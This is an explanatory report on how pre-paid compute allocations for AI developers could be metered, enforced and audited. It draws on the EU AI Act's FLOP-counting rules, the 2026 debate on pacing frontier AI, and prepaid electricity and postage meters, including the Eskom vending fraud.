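# Pre-paid compute allocations for AI developers: metering, enforcement and audit

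## What a pre-paid compute allocation is

A pre-paid compute allocation is a fixed amount of compute that an AI developer receives in advance to use in a given period. Compute here means the computation that chips perform to train or run AI models. The issuer, which may be a government, a treaty body or the company's own board, sets the amount. A meter deducts compute from the allocation as the developer's chips use it, and when the allocation runs out, the chips stop or slow down until the issuer grants more.

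As of early December 2026, no government appears to run such a regime for AI, but its components exist elsewhere. Electricity companies sell power through prepaid meters, supercomputer centres give research groups an account of machine time, and some processor makers keep metering their processors after selling them. Researchers have also designed AI chips that would work only while their licence is valid.

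### What the chips do, and why an issuer can ration it

A current AI model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters. To answer a question, chips turn the text into numbers, combine these with the parameters through many layers of multiplication and addition, and predict the next fragment of text. They repeat this for each fragment that follows. Each addition or multiplication is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. Running a finished model this way is called inference, and it happens every time a customer uses a chatbot.

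Training sets the model's parameters, which start as random values. The chips predict what comes next in a piece of existing text, compare the prediction with the actual text, calculate how much each parameter contributed to the error, and adjust each one slightly. Calculating the corrections takes about twice as much arithmetic as the prediction, so a training step takes roughly three times as much as inference on the same text. Developers repeat this step over trillions of fragments of text for weeks or months, on thousands of chips that constantly exchange results. A training run eventually ends, while inference continues for as long as the model is in service and grows with the number of users.

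The same chips can be used for both training and inference. According to *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, an opinion article in The New Indian Express, a data centre training a successor model looks from outside exactly like one answering users' questions. Training can also include inference, since some methods have a model write many answers and then adjust its parameters towards the better ones. A meter that counts hours of chip time counts training and inference in the same way.

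The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists who do not speak for the UN, summarizes the usual case for controlling compute. Frontier AI needs large amounts of it. Big clusters are hard to hide, their owners or a government can withhold them, and inspectors can measure them. Supply is also concentrated, with TSMC making about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. The most important properties for rationing are that compute needs physical chips and that someone can withhold it and count it. Data and algorithms are unsuitable for rationing because anyone with a copy can make another, whereas an hour of chip time is gone once a developer has used it.

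The same scientists caution that a developer can rent capacity in another country, and that hardware would have to detect tampering for rival states to trust it. Expert opinion on building such verification into hardware ranges from feasible in two years for tens of millions of dollars to impossible. Any fixed allocation could also become too small. The UN Scientific Advisory Board estimates that training compute has doubled every six months over the past decade. If that continued, an allocation just large enough for today's biggest run would cover a sixteenth of the biggest run two years from now.

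### The five parts

A pre-paid compute allocation, like a pre-paid mobile phone plan, has a unit, a meter, credit issued in advance, a cut-off and a ledger.

| Part | Prepaid phone | Cluster of AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | A minute of calls, or a sum of money | A GPU-hour: one AI chip in use or reserved for one hour |
| Meter | The operator's charging computer, which times each call | A counter in the chip, or the software that assigns jobs to chips |
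| Credit | The top-up, less the calls made so far | The GPU-hours that the issuer has loaded, less those spent |
| Cut-off | The network drops the call and blocks new ones | The chips stop or slow down, or no new job starts |
| Ledger | The operator's record of top-ups and calls | A record of credit issued, credit spent and meter readings, for an auditor to check |

Prepaid phone networks usually charge in small steps. The charging computer sets aside credit for one short stretch of the call at a time, and the call drops when the balance cannot cover the next stretch. In many countries, emergency calls still go through on an empty balance. An issuer of compute must also decide, on a larger scale, what to exempt from its cut-off. If the cut-off covers every chip a developer has, a developer that overspends its research budget also loses the ability to serve its customers.

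Suppose a developer has a cluster of 10,000 chips and an allocation of 21.6 million GPU-hours. Running day and night, the chips use 240,000 GPU-hours a day, so the allocation lasts 90 days. At half load, it lasts 180 days. The issuer could also send the allocation in instalments of 7.2 million GPU-hours every 30 days. The allocation is then the whole grant for the period, and the credit is only the part that has arrived and has not been used. Small instalments limit the damage if a meter fails or the developer breaks its conditions, but they require more frequent contact between the issuer and the chips.

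### One overrun under five rules

Several other rules also set compute thresholds, and the differences become clear when a developer crosses one in the middle of a job. For example, a developer might start a training run on 1 January that needs 20 million GPU-hours, when the limit for the year is 10 million. Using 10,000 chips, the developer would reach the limit on about 11 February, halfway through the run.

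If the limit is a reporting threshold, a developer that crosses it must tell a regulator but can continue the run. The EU AI Act works roughly this way, attaching duties to a count of FLOP. OhmyNews' *다리오 아모데이의 AI 속도조절론, 속내는 경쟁자 죽이기?* reports that David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's council of science advisers, claims Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, is lobbying Congress for such a threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP. This is a critic's allegation, but even if it is right, the threshold would determine which developers the law covers without limiting how much compute they use. By the same account, frontier models now take about 10²⁷ FLOP, a hundred times that threshold.

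If the developer pays after using the compute, as is common for rented cloud chips, it finishes in late March and pays for 20 million hours. Only the price discourages it from using extra hours, and the price is a weak deterrent if the company expects the model to earn more than those hours cost.

A yearly cap forbids the second half of the run. But if the auditor adds up the readings only at the end of December, the developer will already have had the finished model for nine months, and may have sold access to it or used it to build the next one. The regulator can fine the developer but cannot undo what the developer has learned.

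A limit on chip purchases caps how fast a developer can train a model, but not the total compute it can use. A developer that lawfully buys 10,000 chips can get up to 87.6 million GPU-hours from them in a year, and more if it trains for longer.

Under a pre-paid allocation, the chips stop on 11 February, when the credit runs out. Developers save the parameters at intervals during training, so the developer loses only the work done since the last save, and the run can resume if the issuer grants more credit. In the meantime, the developer has a half-trained model, which may already be useful, and could move it to unmetered compute, meaning chips that it can use and that no recognised meter counts. The cut-off's effectiveness therefore depends on how many of the available chips are metered. The issuer will also be under pressure, because a company with half a model and an idle cluster will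 ask for more credit. If the issuer always agrees, the allocation no longer limits training. Asking for the planned size of each run before it begins would reduce that pressure but not remove it, because runs overshoot their plans.

### Five ideas from computer security

Designs for metering AI chips borrow heavily from computer security because an AI developer may have the chips and their counters in its own building, and it gains from every hour that the meter misses. A phone customer cannot reach the meter, which sits in the operator's network.

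A digital signature lets a chip check who sent a message. The issuer uses a secret number, the private key, to compute a short code from the message. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the code fits the message, but cannot use that key to produce a new code. If a developer changed "1,000 hours" to "9,000 hours" in a signed grant of credit, the code would no longer match.

Replay means sending a genuine message more than once. A signature doesn't prevent this, because an exact copy of the message still has a valid signature. A developer could therefore load the same 1,000 hours every morning.

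A nonce, a number used only once, prevents old grants from being reused. The chip generates a new nonce, the issuer includes it in the signed grant, and the chip accepts a grant only if it contains the nonce now pending.

Secure boot protects the meter in the chip's firmware, the low-level software that starts and controls the chip. When the chip powers up, a small program that the manufacturer permanently built into the hardware checks the firmware's signature before running it. If a developer had rewritten the firmware to remove the meter, it would fail this check and not start.

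Attestation extends that assurance to someone far away. The chip uses a private key to sign a report of its identity and the software it runs, and the issuer or an auditor checks the report against the manufacturer's records. Other equipment can also attest. For example, the UN Scientific Advisory Board describes power meters, added to existing hardware, that would detect tampering and attest to energy use over time, though they would not show what the chips were computing. Attestation also depends on the key staying secret, and a developer has plenty of unsupervised access to the hardware that stores it.

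### The pacing debate of 2026

Interest in such tools rose in July 2026, when more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" (The Decoder, *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*). IFP, a Washington think tank, later counted more than 1,300. The signatories wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (quoted in Fortune, 2026) and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them. They did not ask for a stop or a pause. They were worried about automated AI research, in which models do a growing share of the work of building their successors. IFP points out that the request could cover many different measures.

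In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). First, outside evaluators would work inside each company. Companies in democratic countries would then agree, with government support, to limit the rate of unchecked progress. The last step would be an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. According to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*, the essay also suggested limits on training compute as one option, but said developers could circumvent them more easily than assessments of how a model behaves.

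Amodei's second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), of 30 November, is more specific and moves further from compute. He names five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI systems building ever better AI systems), and pacing itself. The five do not include a cap on compute, and he again rejects a stop or pause as infeasible and undesirable. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) summarizes the speed limit as a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before developers use a powerful new model to build its successors, and pacing as safety thresholds that a company must meet before it advances further.

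Anthropic's own first steps don't include a pre-paid compute allocation either. The company has delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks. It has also promised that for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on more capable AI. The mathematician Olle Häggström quotes the promise in full, and finds it hopelessly inadequate, in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). The promise restricts how Anthropic uses one model but doesn't limit its total compute. During those 14 days, the company could still run its whole cluster at full load, answering customers' questions or doing research with the previous model.

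On the same day, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), developers would have to show adequate safeguards at successive capability thresholds, and the company's preferred yardstick is perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. The report mentions no limit on compute. The statement also lacks an enforcement mechanism, according to Webtekno's *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi*, and OpenAI's chief scientist concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between companies. A capability threshold applies to the model that training produces, so a developer can measure capability only once it has a finished or unfinished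 model to test. A compute allocation instead limits the computation used in training, and as methods improve, the same number of FLOP yields a more capable model.

Limits on compute remain part of the wider discussion, however. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) distinguishes input limits from safety gates and speed limits. A pre-paid allocation is an input limit, while the two November texts call mainly for gates and, in Amodei's case, a speed limit. Leicht writes that input limits are popular because they are easy to measure and agree to, but they also seem fairly easy to game. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, treats restrictions on compute or automated research as the most representative form of pacing when it estimates how a US slowdown would affect China.

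Indirect but consistent evidence suggests that no pre-paid regime is in force yet. On 18 November, Leicht still described pacing as something no one knew how to implement, and IFP lists technology for verifying AI compute among those the US government should help prototype. When US officials restrained developers in 2026, they restricted access to finished models. Anthropic suspended two of its models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers, as Fortune reports.

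## Counting compute: the method of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires developers to count compute but does not ration it. The law presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is as capable as the most advanced models and poses a systemic risk. Its developer must then evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate such models, restrict access to them and fine their developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Amendments in July postponed other parts of the Act but left these duties in place (Mondaq, *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*).

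The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set out the counting rules. They are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. A developer must estimate the compute for a model before starting the model's first large training run. Lawmakers considered this feasible because companies plan such runs and set compute aside for them in advance. If the estimate exceeds the threshold, the developer has two weeks to notify the Commission. The notification includes the total to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and an explanation of the method. If the estimate is lower, the developer must keep checking the compute it actually uses in case the model crosses the threshold later.

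### Two ways to estimate a training run

The first method starts from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

C is the training compute in FLOP, N the number of chips, L the length of the run in seconds and H the peak speed of one chip in FLOP per second. U is utilisation, the share of that peak that the chips actually reach. Chips fall well short of their peak because they spend time waiting for data from memory and from each other. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of AI models, puts typical utilisation in large training runs at 30–50% on its methods page, *Estimation*.

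The second method starts from the model:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens, the fragments of text on which the developer trains the model. For each token, the prediction takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition, and calculating the corrections takes about four more. "Mixture-of-experts" models use only some of their parameters for any one token, so Epoch AI counts only the active ones. If a model had a trillion parameters but used 50 billion per token, counting all of them would overstate its compute twentyfold.

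The European Commission illustrates both methods with small models. One has 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens, so the second formula gives 7.5 × 10²² FLOP. Training another took 370,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia H100 chips. With a peak of 989 trillion FLOP per second per chip and an assumed utilisation of 50%, the hardware formula gives 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP.

The earlier allocation of 21.6 million GPU-hours is a larger example, which lets 10,000 chips run for 90 days. If the chips are H100s at 40% utilisation, each with a peak speed of roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, the total is 10,000 × 7,776,000 seconds × 10¹⁵ × 0.4, or about 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Training a model with 250 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens would take about as much, 3.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP by the second formula. The cluster performs 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, so it crosses the Act's threshold after 29 of the 90 days.

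### Which work counts

The European Commission generally expects developers to count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, including the main training run, fine-tuning (further training for particular tasks or behaviour) and the generation of synthetic data (training material that a model writes). If a model writes 100 samples and the developer trains on the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts. A developer that builds a model from the parameters of earlier models must also add the compute used to train those earlier models.

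The exceptions are broad. Developers may leave out the compute used for evaluations and safety testing, for generating synthetic data that anyone can access, and for training reward models, which grade another model's answers. They may also leave out the training of a larger parent model whose outputs they use to train a smaller one. Failed experiments with synthetic data don't count, nor does exploratory research that improves the new model only through what the staff learned from it.

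These exceptions make sense for classifying one finished model, but an allocation with the same exceptions would leave out much of the work that makes future models more capable. Some of them would also be impossible to apply in real time, because a meter has to deduct credit while an experiment runs, before anyone knows whether the developer will discard the result.

The count also applies to each model separately. A developer could train three models with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP each and stay below the threshold, although the total would be 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies another company's model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. An allocation would instead need one running total per developer, across all its models and experiments.

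### Four possible units of credit

The Act counts in FLOP, but an issuer could also load credit in GPU-hours, clock cycles or H100-equivalent hours. Developers' incentives depend on the unit. A developer can get more operations from a chip by raising utilisation or by storing numbers in fewer bits, which makes each operation faster but less exact. It can also buy newer chips. The table shows how many more operations the same credit would cover after these changes.

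| Unit of credit | Numbers of 8 bits instead of 16 | Utilisation of 50% instead of 40% | A chip generation twice as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP | No more | No more | No more |
| GPU-hour | Up to twice as many | 25% more | Twice as many |
| Clock cycle | Up to twice as many | 25% more | Up to twice as many, less any gain from a faster clock |
| H100-equivalent hour | Up to twice as many | 25% more | No more, if the conversion ratio is right |

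FLOP are the hardest of the four units to exploit. Faster or busier chips finish the work sooner but use the same credit. The European Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its precision, so a developer with a FLOP balance would even have a slight reason to choose higher precision, since it would use no extra credit. But FLOP are harder to measure than time. Anyone can time a chip with a clock, whereas counting its operations requires a trustworthy counter inside the chip or a formula that depends on the developer's own figures. The counter and the formula would sometimes give different totals. For example, developers often save memory by having chips discard intermediate results and calculate them again. The Commission lets developers leave out this repeated work, but a counter in the chip would include it.

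GPU-hours are easy to count, but the amount of computation each one provides changes. In the example, 21.6 million GPU-hours provided 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the developer switched to 8-bit numbers and raised utilisation to 50%, the same hours could provide up to 7.8 × 10²⁵. If it also replaced its H100s with Google's TPUv7, which performs about 2.3 times as many operations according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, they could provide about 1.8 × 10²⁶, nearly six times the original amount. Less exact operations contribute somewhat less to training, so the real gain would be smaller. Even without such a deliberate switch, the computation per GPU-hour grows as chips improve. Epoch AI finds that the peak speed of the chips used for notable training runs has grown about 1.4 times a year, which doubles the computation a GPU-hour can provide every two years.

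Some designs for chip licences measure use in clock cycles, the ticks of the signal that times a chip's operations. Running the clock faster increases the work done per GPU-hour but not per cycle. With credit counted in cycles, a developer could make it last longer by slowing the clock while the chip waits for data.

H100-equivalents correct for the differences between chips. Epoch AI calculates the ratio from peak speed with 8-bit numbers, because it understands that major AI labs now widely train with them. At that ratio, one TPUv7-hour would use up 2.3 H100-equivalent hours of an allocation. But the ratio depends on the number format. IFP's estimate of the US lead over China in AI compute produced in 2026, assuming no chip exports to China and no smuggling, ranged from 21 to 49 times depending on whether IFP rated Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips at 8 or 4 bits. If an issuer fixed the Blackwell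 ratio at 8 bits, it would deduct too little from the allocations of developers that trained with 4-bit numbers.

One remedy is to multiply a chip's peak speed by the number of bits, as Epoch AI does when it compares price and performance. A chip that is twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16 then gets the same score in both formats. But peak speed is a theoretical maximum, and inference also depends heavily on memory and on communication between chips, which Epoch AI added to its comparison of inference hardware in November 2026. A ratio that is fair for training may therefore overcount or undercount inference.

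Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log GPU-hours by chip type, convert them to a common unit such as H100-equivalents and publish the conversion ratios. This seems the most practical basis for an allocation today. It requires only a list of chips and a record of how long they ran, and it removes most of the reward for buying newer hardware. Developers could still get more computation from the same allocation through lower precision and better utilisation, so the issuer would have to accept this or reduce the allocation to allow for it.

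### What a fixed quota buys as algorithms improve

Even if FLOP are measured perfectly, the same number produces more capability each year as training methods improve. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts this gain at roughly two to six times a year, based on a 2024 study. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses three times as a conservative figure and cites a newer estimate of about six. Individual comparisons of models in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) give a much wider range. The compute needed to match an earlier model fell by a factor of 2 to 400 a year, with a median of about 10, though the researchers call this method quite unreliable.

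Suppose an issuer sets a fixed quota of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP per training run, about 3% of what frontier models now reportedly use. If efficiency doubles every year, the quota will be enough to train a model that matches today's frontier models after about five years. If efficiency triples every year, this will take a little over three years, and if it grows sixfold every year, about two.

A quota would still slow developers considerably. *From AGI to ASI* estimates that "effective compute" grows about tenfold a year, with factors of 1.5 from better hardware per dollar, 2.5 from larger investment and 3 from better algorithms. A fixed FLOP quota removes the first two and leaves the threefold gain from algorithms. Under a quota in GPU-hours, developers would also benefit from the yearly rise in chip speed, for a combined gain of about 4.2 times. Progress in algorithms might also slow if experiments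 counted against the same quota, since all these estimates come from years when developers' compute was growing rapidly.

If efficiency triples every year, the issuer could keep the attainable capability constant by cutting the quota by two-thirds a year. With the same cut, effective compute would still double every year if efficiency grew sixfold, and would shrink by a third if efficiency only doubled. A single rate may not suit every developer either. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that the gains depend strongly on scale. An earlier study had estimated a 22,000-fold improvement over ten years, or 2.7 times a year, but for very small training runs of 10¹⁶ FLOP the gain could be only 20-fold, or 1.35 times a year. Progress was also uneven, so a fixed yearly cut would have been too harsh before a breakthrough and too mild after it. At 2023 levels of compute, 72%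 of the measured gain (on a logarithmic scale) came from the move to the Transformer, the network design behind current language models.

The EU has no formula for updating its compute threshold, but the Commission must adjust it when technological progress makes that necessary. A review was among the Commission's priorities in February 2026, according to an internal note described in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). By April the Commission had still not committed to an update, although tens of models were about to pass 10²⁵ FLOP, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026). Critics worry that a fixed threshold covers too many models as training runs grow, which argues for raising it, whereas there is a case for lowering a quota over time because it becomes more generous as algorithms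 improve.

### From a one-time estimate to a running balance

The European Commission accepts any estimate that, in the developer's best judgement, is accurate to within 30%. That is accurate enough for checking a threshold. The run in the example comes to 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and a 30% error would put the true figure between 2.2 and 4.0 × 10²⁵, still above the threshold of 10²⁵. For a pre-paid balance, the same error amounts to 6.5 million GPU-hours, or 27 more days on the whole cluster. Rounding the total to two significant figures is also too coarse for a balance, because a meter that counts in steps of 10²⁴ FLOP, which the cluster performs in about three days, would not register a single day's work.

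A developer also has more room to cheat on a balance than on a threshold. To bring the example under the threshold, it would have to claim a utilisation of under 13%, which no auditor familiar with large training runs should believe. Claiming 30% instead of 40% would be plausible, and on a FLOP balance it would save a quarter of the credit, equivalent to more than 22 days of work. The developer could repeat this in every period.

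Outsiders currently have little evidence to contradict such a claim. Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that none of the EU, the US and the UK has set up an independent technical means of verifying the training compute that developers report. Estimates from public information are too imprecise, since Epoch AI says even its most confident ones could be off by a factor of three in either direction. Measurements at the chips could be more accurate. In a small laboratory test described in *FLOP Around and Find Out*, an estimate from outside readings such as power draw had a median error of about 10%, which would still be nine days of computing on the example cluster.

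H100 chips already contain counters that track FLOP, but Nvidia designed them for debugging. Ansari considers them the weakest basis for a meter when a developer wants to cheat, because firmware can access them.

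## Prepaid electricity meters and postage meters

An electricity company with prepaid customers has much the same problem as an issuer of compute, because its meters are in the customers' own buildings. Many companies rely on the Standard Transfer Specification (STS), a method first developed for Africa of sending credit to meters. It became an international standard, IEC 62055-41, in 2007. The STS Association's *Global Footprint of the Association* puts its use at more than 75 million meters in 100 countries. The association's *Introduction to the Standard Transfer Specification (STS)* describes the association as a non-profit company in South Africa that looks after the standard, accredits test laboratories and manages the supply of encryption keys to manufacturers.

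STS sends information only from the shop to the meter. The meter needs no phone line or internet connection, because the customer carries the credit home as a 20-digit number and types it in. The industry calls this number a "token", but it is unrelated to the tokens in AI training, so this report uses the term "credit code" instead.

### From the shop to the switch

The full rules are in SASO's *Electricity metering* (2019), a draft Saudi adoption of the 2018 edition of the standard. A sale begins when the customer pays and gives the meter's number. The vendor's computer usually converts the payment into kilowatt-hours at the customer's tariff, then assembles a 66-bit message. The table shows the standard's example message, for a sale of 25.6 kilowatt-hours on 25 March 1996 at 13:55.

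| Field | Length | Content in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Class | 2 bits | 0, a transfer of credit |
| Service | 4 bits | 0, electricity |
| Random number | 4 bits | 11 |
| Time of issue | 24 bits | 1,698,595 minutes since the start of 1993 |
| Amount | 16 bits | 256 tenths of a kilowatt-hour |
| Checksum | 16 bits | A number calculated from the other fields |

The vendor's system then encrypts everything except the class, using a key that belongs to that one meter. A secure device at the point of sale calculates each meter's key from a master key, the vending key, which covers a whole group of meters, so the system doesn't need to store millions of keys. The STS Association's *Decoder Key* lists five other inputs, including the meter's number and the customer's tariff. The meter has the same key in its memory, put there by the manufacturer or a later key change, and nobody can read it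 out through the meter's normal functions. The encrypted message in the example, written as a decimal number, is 5104 3465 4434 2085 6213.

When the customer types in this number, the meter decrypts it and recalculates the checksum. If the customer enters it in a neighbour's meter, that meter's key decrypts it into a meaningless string of bits, and the checksum almost certainly fails. A random number would pass the checksum about once in 65,536 attempts, and the other fields would still have to make sense.

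Anyone can calculate the checksum, so the protection comes from the secrecy of the key that the meter and the vendor share. This is weaker than a digital signature, for which the meter would need only a public key. A thief who extracts the key from an STS meter can write valid codes for that meter, and one who obtains the vending key can write them for every meter in the group.

Next, the meter checks whether the customer has already used the code. It can't send the vendor a fresh nonce, so it relies on the time of issue. The meter stores the issue times of at least the last 50 codes it accepted. It rejects a code whose time is already on the list or is earlier than the oldest entry. Otherwise it accepts the code and replaces the oldest entry with the new time. Customers can therefore enter codes out of order, and the meter doesn't need a working clock, because it only compares the numbers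 it receives. If the vendor issues two codes for the same meter in the same minute, its computer dates the second one a minute later. The manufacturer fills the list with the date of manufacture, so a new meter rejects codes issued before it was made.

If the code passes, the meter adds the amount to its credit register. It deducts electricity as the household uses it, and when the credit reaches zero, a switch inside the meter disconnects the supply. The next valid code adds more credit.

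Other codes change what the meter does. One sets a maximum power, which lets the company restrict a household without disconnecting it. Another sets the credit to zero, but a customer who has to type it in has little reason to do so. Test codes are unencrypted and work on every STS meter. On a meter without credit, a test code may briefly close the switch and restore the supply. Under SASO's text, each company and its supplier agree whether to allow this.

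### The count that ran out in November 2024

The time of issue is a 24-bit count of minutes from 1 January 1993, so its largest value is 2²⁴ − 1, or 16,777,215 minutes, which is about 31.9 years. The STS Association's *Token Identifier (TID)* gives the last minute as 20:15 on 24 November 2024. The count would then have restarted from zero, so new codes would have carried the same times as codes from 1993, and meters would have rejected them as too old. Households would have kept their remaining credit but could not have added more.

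The solution was to count from 2014 instead, which works until November 2045. However, a meter compares only the numbers, not the dates they represent, so it had to clear its list of used codes before it could accept small numbers again. Every old code that a customer had kept would then have looked unused, so the meter also needed a new key to stop old codes from decrypting properly.

A company changes a meter's key with special codes that contain the new key, encrypted under the old one. Somebody has to enter at least two codes (40 digits) for the older 64-bit keys, and four codes (80 digits) for the newer 128-bit keys. The meter cancels the change if it isn't finished within a time limit of three to ten minutes. Meters that couldn't clear their list this way had to be replaced.

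The standard describes three ways to organise the work. Technicians could visit every meter, which lets the company check off one area after another but is "expensive in manpower". The vending system could print the key-change codes with a customer's next purchase. This is far cheaper, but the company can't know whether the customer has entered the codes until the purchase after that, and anyone who tries the credit code first will find it doesn't work. The third option, asking customers to collect their codes by a deadline, is the least desirable because it might worry them unnecessarily. In every case, either an employee or the customer has to go to each meter, as an association representative explained in Engineering News' *Industry body pioneers awareness programme to upgrade vending systems*.

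Enlit World's *D-day for prepay meter TID rollover* estimates that over 500 utilities had 70 million STS meters installed. The STS Association warned that the change would affect all STS meters, but fewer than 70 million probably needed new keys, because manufacturers were supposed to set meters made from 2014 onwards to the new starting date. Industrial News reports that Eskom, South Africa's state-owned power company, managed 6.9 million of the country's 11 million or so STS meters. If a technician could visit 20 meters a day, visiting all of Eskom's would take 345,000 working days, or a year's work for nearly 1,400 technicians.

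The association had advised utilities on the change for more than four years and recommended finishing at least a year early, but some meters were still outstanding as the deadline arrived, according to Enlit World. It is unclear how many meters missed the deadline worldwide or how much the change cost overall.

The date in November 2024 followed from the size of a field and was the same for every meter that counted from 1993, regardless of the age of its keys. Daily Maverick's *Security by design and planned evolution* (2026) defends the change as a planned renewal that prevents companies from relying on the same keys indefinitely. This is partly true, since some keys had probably been in use for many years and companies could introduce stronger encryption at the same time. But STS already had a separate method for retiring keys. The STS Association's *Key Expiry Number (KEN)* describes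 an expiry number that the meter compares with the first 8 bits of the time of issue. These bits change every 65,536 minutes, so a company could let keys expire at intervals of about 45 days, in different groups of meters at different times.

### The fraudulent codes at Eskom

In December 2024, a month after the deadline, Eskom disclosed a fraud that its meters could not detect. Its 2024 results referred to a forensic report on a breach of its Online Vending System, which people had used to generate and distribute prepaid codes that nobody had properly paid for. In a July 2025 statement, Eskom (2025) acknowledged weaknesses in the system's physical security and cybersecurity but did not say what they were.

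Employees seem to have been central to the fraud. ITWeb reports suspected collusion by staff to bypass controls, and the Bureau for Economic Research, a South African institute, called the case "a major internal corruption scandal" (quoted in BusinessTech's *Major corruption scandal hits Eskom* (2025)). The protections in STS do little against such insiders. A code from the real vending system has the right key, a correct checksum and a new time of issue. The meter can't check whether a customer paid for the code, so it adds the credit and Eskom supplies the electricity for free.

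The size of the loss is uncertain. According to ITWeb, Eskom reported in its annual results that it had lost millions to theft, fraud and administrative errors, and warned that the breach could increase these losses. Eskom did not give a separate figure for the fraudulent codes. Inside Politic reports that industry analysts thought the damage could run into hundreds of millions of rand, but it gives neither their names nor their method, so the figure is little more than a guess.

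By July 2025, Eskom had suspended the implicated employees who still worked there, restricted physical and digital access to the system, improved its monitoring and brought in an outside IT firm. It was also speeding up the purchase of a new vending system. Two months later, it said fraud had fallen to "very low levels of activity", helped by smart meters that allow detection in nearly real time (Engineering News, *Eskom reports major gains in containing online vending system breach*). Eskom also said that no new problems had appeared by January 2026 (Burger, 2026, *Eskom reports no new breaches in online vending system*). All of this comes from Eskom, which has an interest in reassuring its customers. In July 2025, it was also withholding the findings of its investigation until the work was complete.

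Utilities can limit such damage by dividing their meters into smaller groups, each with its own vending key. The standard advises them to consider the theft of keys and point-of-sale devices when choosing these groups. Smaller groups reduce the number of meters a dishonest vendor can reach, but they don't reveal the fraud. To detect it, a utility has to compare the credit in its meters with the payments it received, and a basic STS meter sends no data back. Somebody has to read the meter, or the utility has to infer the fraud from having supplied more electricity than it sold. This is probably why smart meters were so useful to Eskom.

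### The two registers of a postage meter

A postage meter has this comparison built in. Businesses use it to print proof of payment on their letters and parcels instead of buying stamps. In the United States, the Postal Service approves each type of meter and authorises the companies that supply them. Like a prepaid electricity meter, a postage meter holds credit, and it stops printing when the credit is too low.

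The meter keeps two counts. The descending register shows the credit left, and falls with each item printed. The ascending register shows the value of all postage the machine has ever printed, and only goes up. Printing moves the same amount from one to the other, so their sum changes only when someone adds credit:

D + A = L

A postage meter's descending register records the credit remaining, and its ascending register records the total postage printed. Together they should equal all the credit ever loaded. If a business loads $500 and prints postage worth $120, the registers show $380 and $120. If it then adds $200, they show $580 and $120, which add up to $700. The provider's records should also show payments of $700.

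If an employee of the provider had secretly loaded another $100, the sum would be $800 and the next reading would reveal the fraud. The same check would have exposed Eskom's fraudulent codes if someone had read the registers and compared them with payments recorded in a separate system. A person who can both issue false credit and edit the payment records can hide the fraud by making the two match.

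The check can't detect postage that a customer prints without changing either register, because the sum remains correct. The registers therefore need to be in a tamper-resistant device, and the postal service needs to examine mail for postage that no meter recorded. An issuer of compute would similarly need a meter that developers can't bypass, and would have to search for chips that lack one.

For a cluster of AI chips, the two registers would record GPU-hours left and GPU-hours used. In the example of 21.6 million GPU-hours in three equal instalments, the issuer would have loaded 14.4 million by the second month. If the chips then reported 9 million used and 6.4 million left, the sum would be 15.4 million, and the auditor would have to find out where the extra million came from. A single register for credit could not reveal the discrepancy, because 6.4 million hours left would be plausible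 for a cluster that had run at less than full load.

### Emergency credit

The consequences of a prepaid meter cutting off supply depend on when it happens. A family that runs out of credit on a Sunday night in January may lose its heating and have nowhere to buy more credit. In Great Britain, the energy regulator, Ofgem, therefore requires suppliers to soften the cut-off where the meter technically allows it.

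Suppliers must offer prepaid customers emergency credit, a small loan for when the balance is low or empty. The supplier recovers it from later payments. Suppliers must also offer "friendly-hours" credit, which keeps the supply on overnight, at weekends and on public holidays, when customers may find it hard to top up. Customers pay for this electricity afterwards. Those in vulnerable situations can also get additional support credit.

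These rules postpone disconnection more than they prevent it. A household that can't afford the next payment will also struggle to repay the emergency credit, and once its ordinary and emergency credit have both run out during the day, the meter may disconnect it. The rules are most useful when the difficulty is temporary, such as a closed shop or a late payment.

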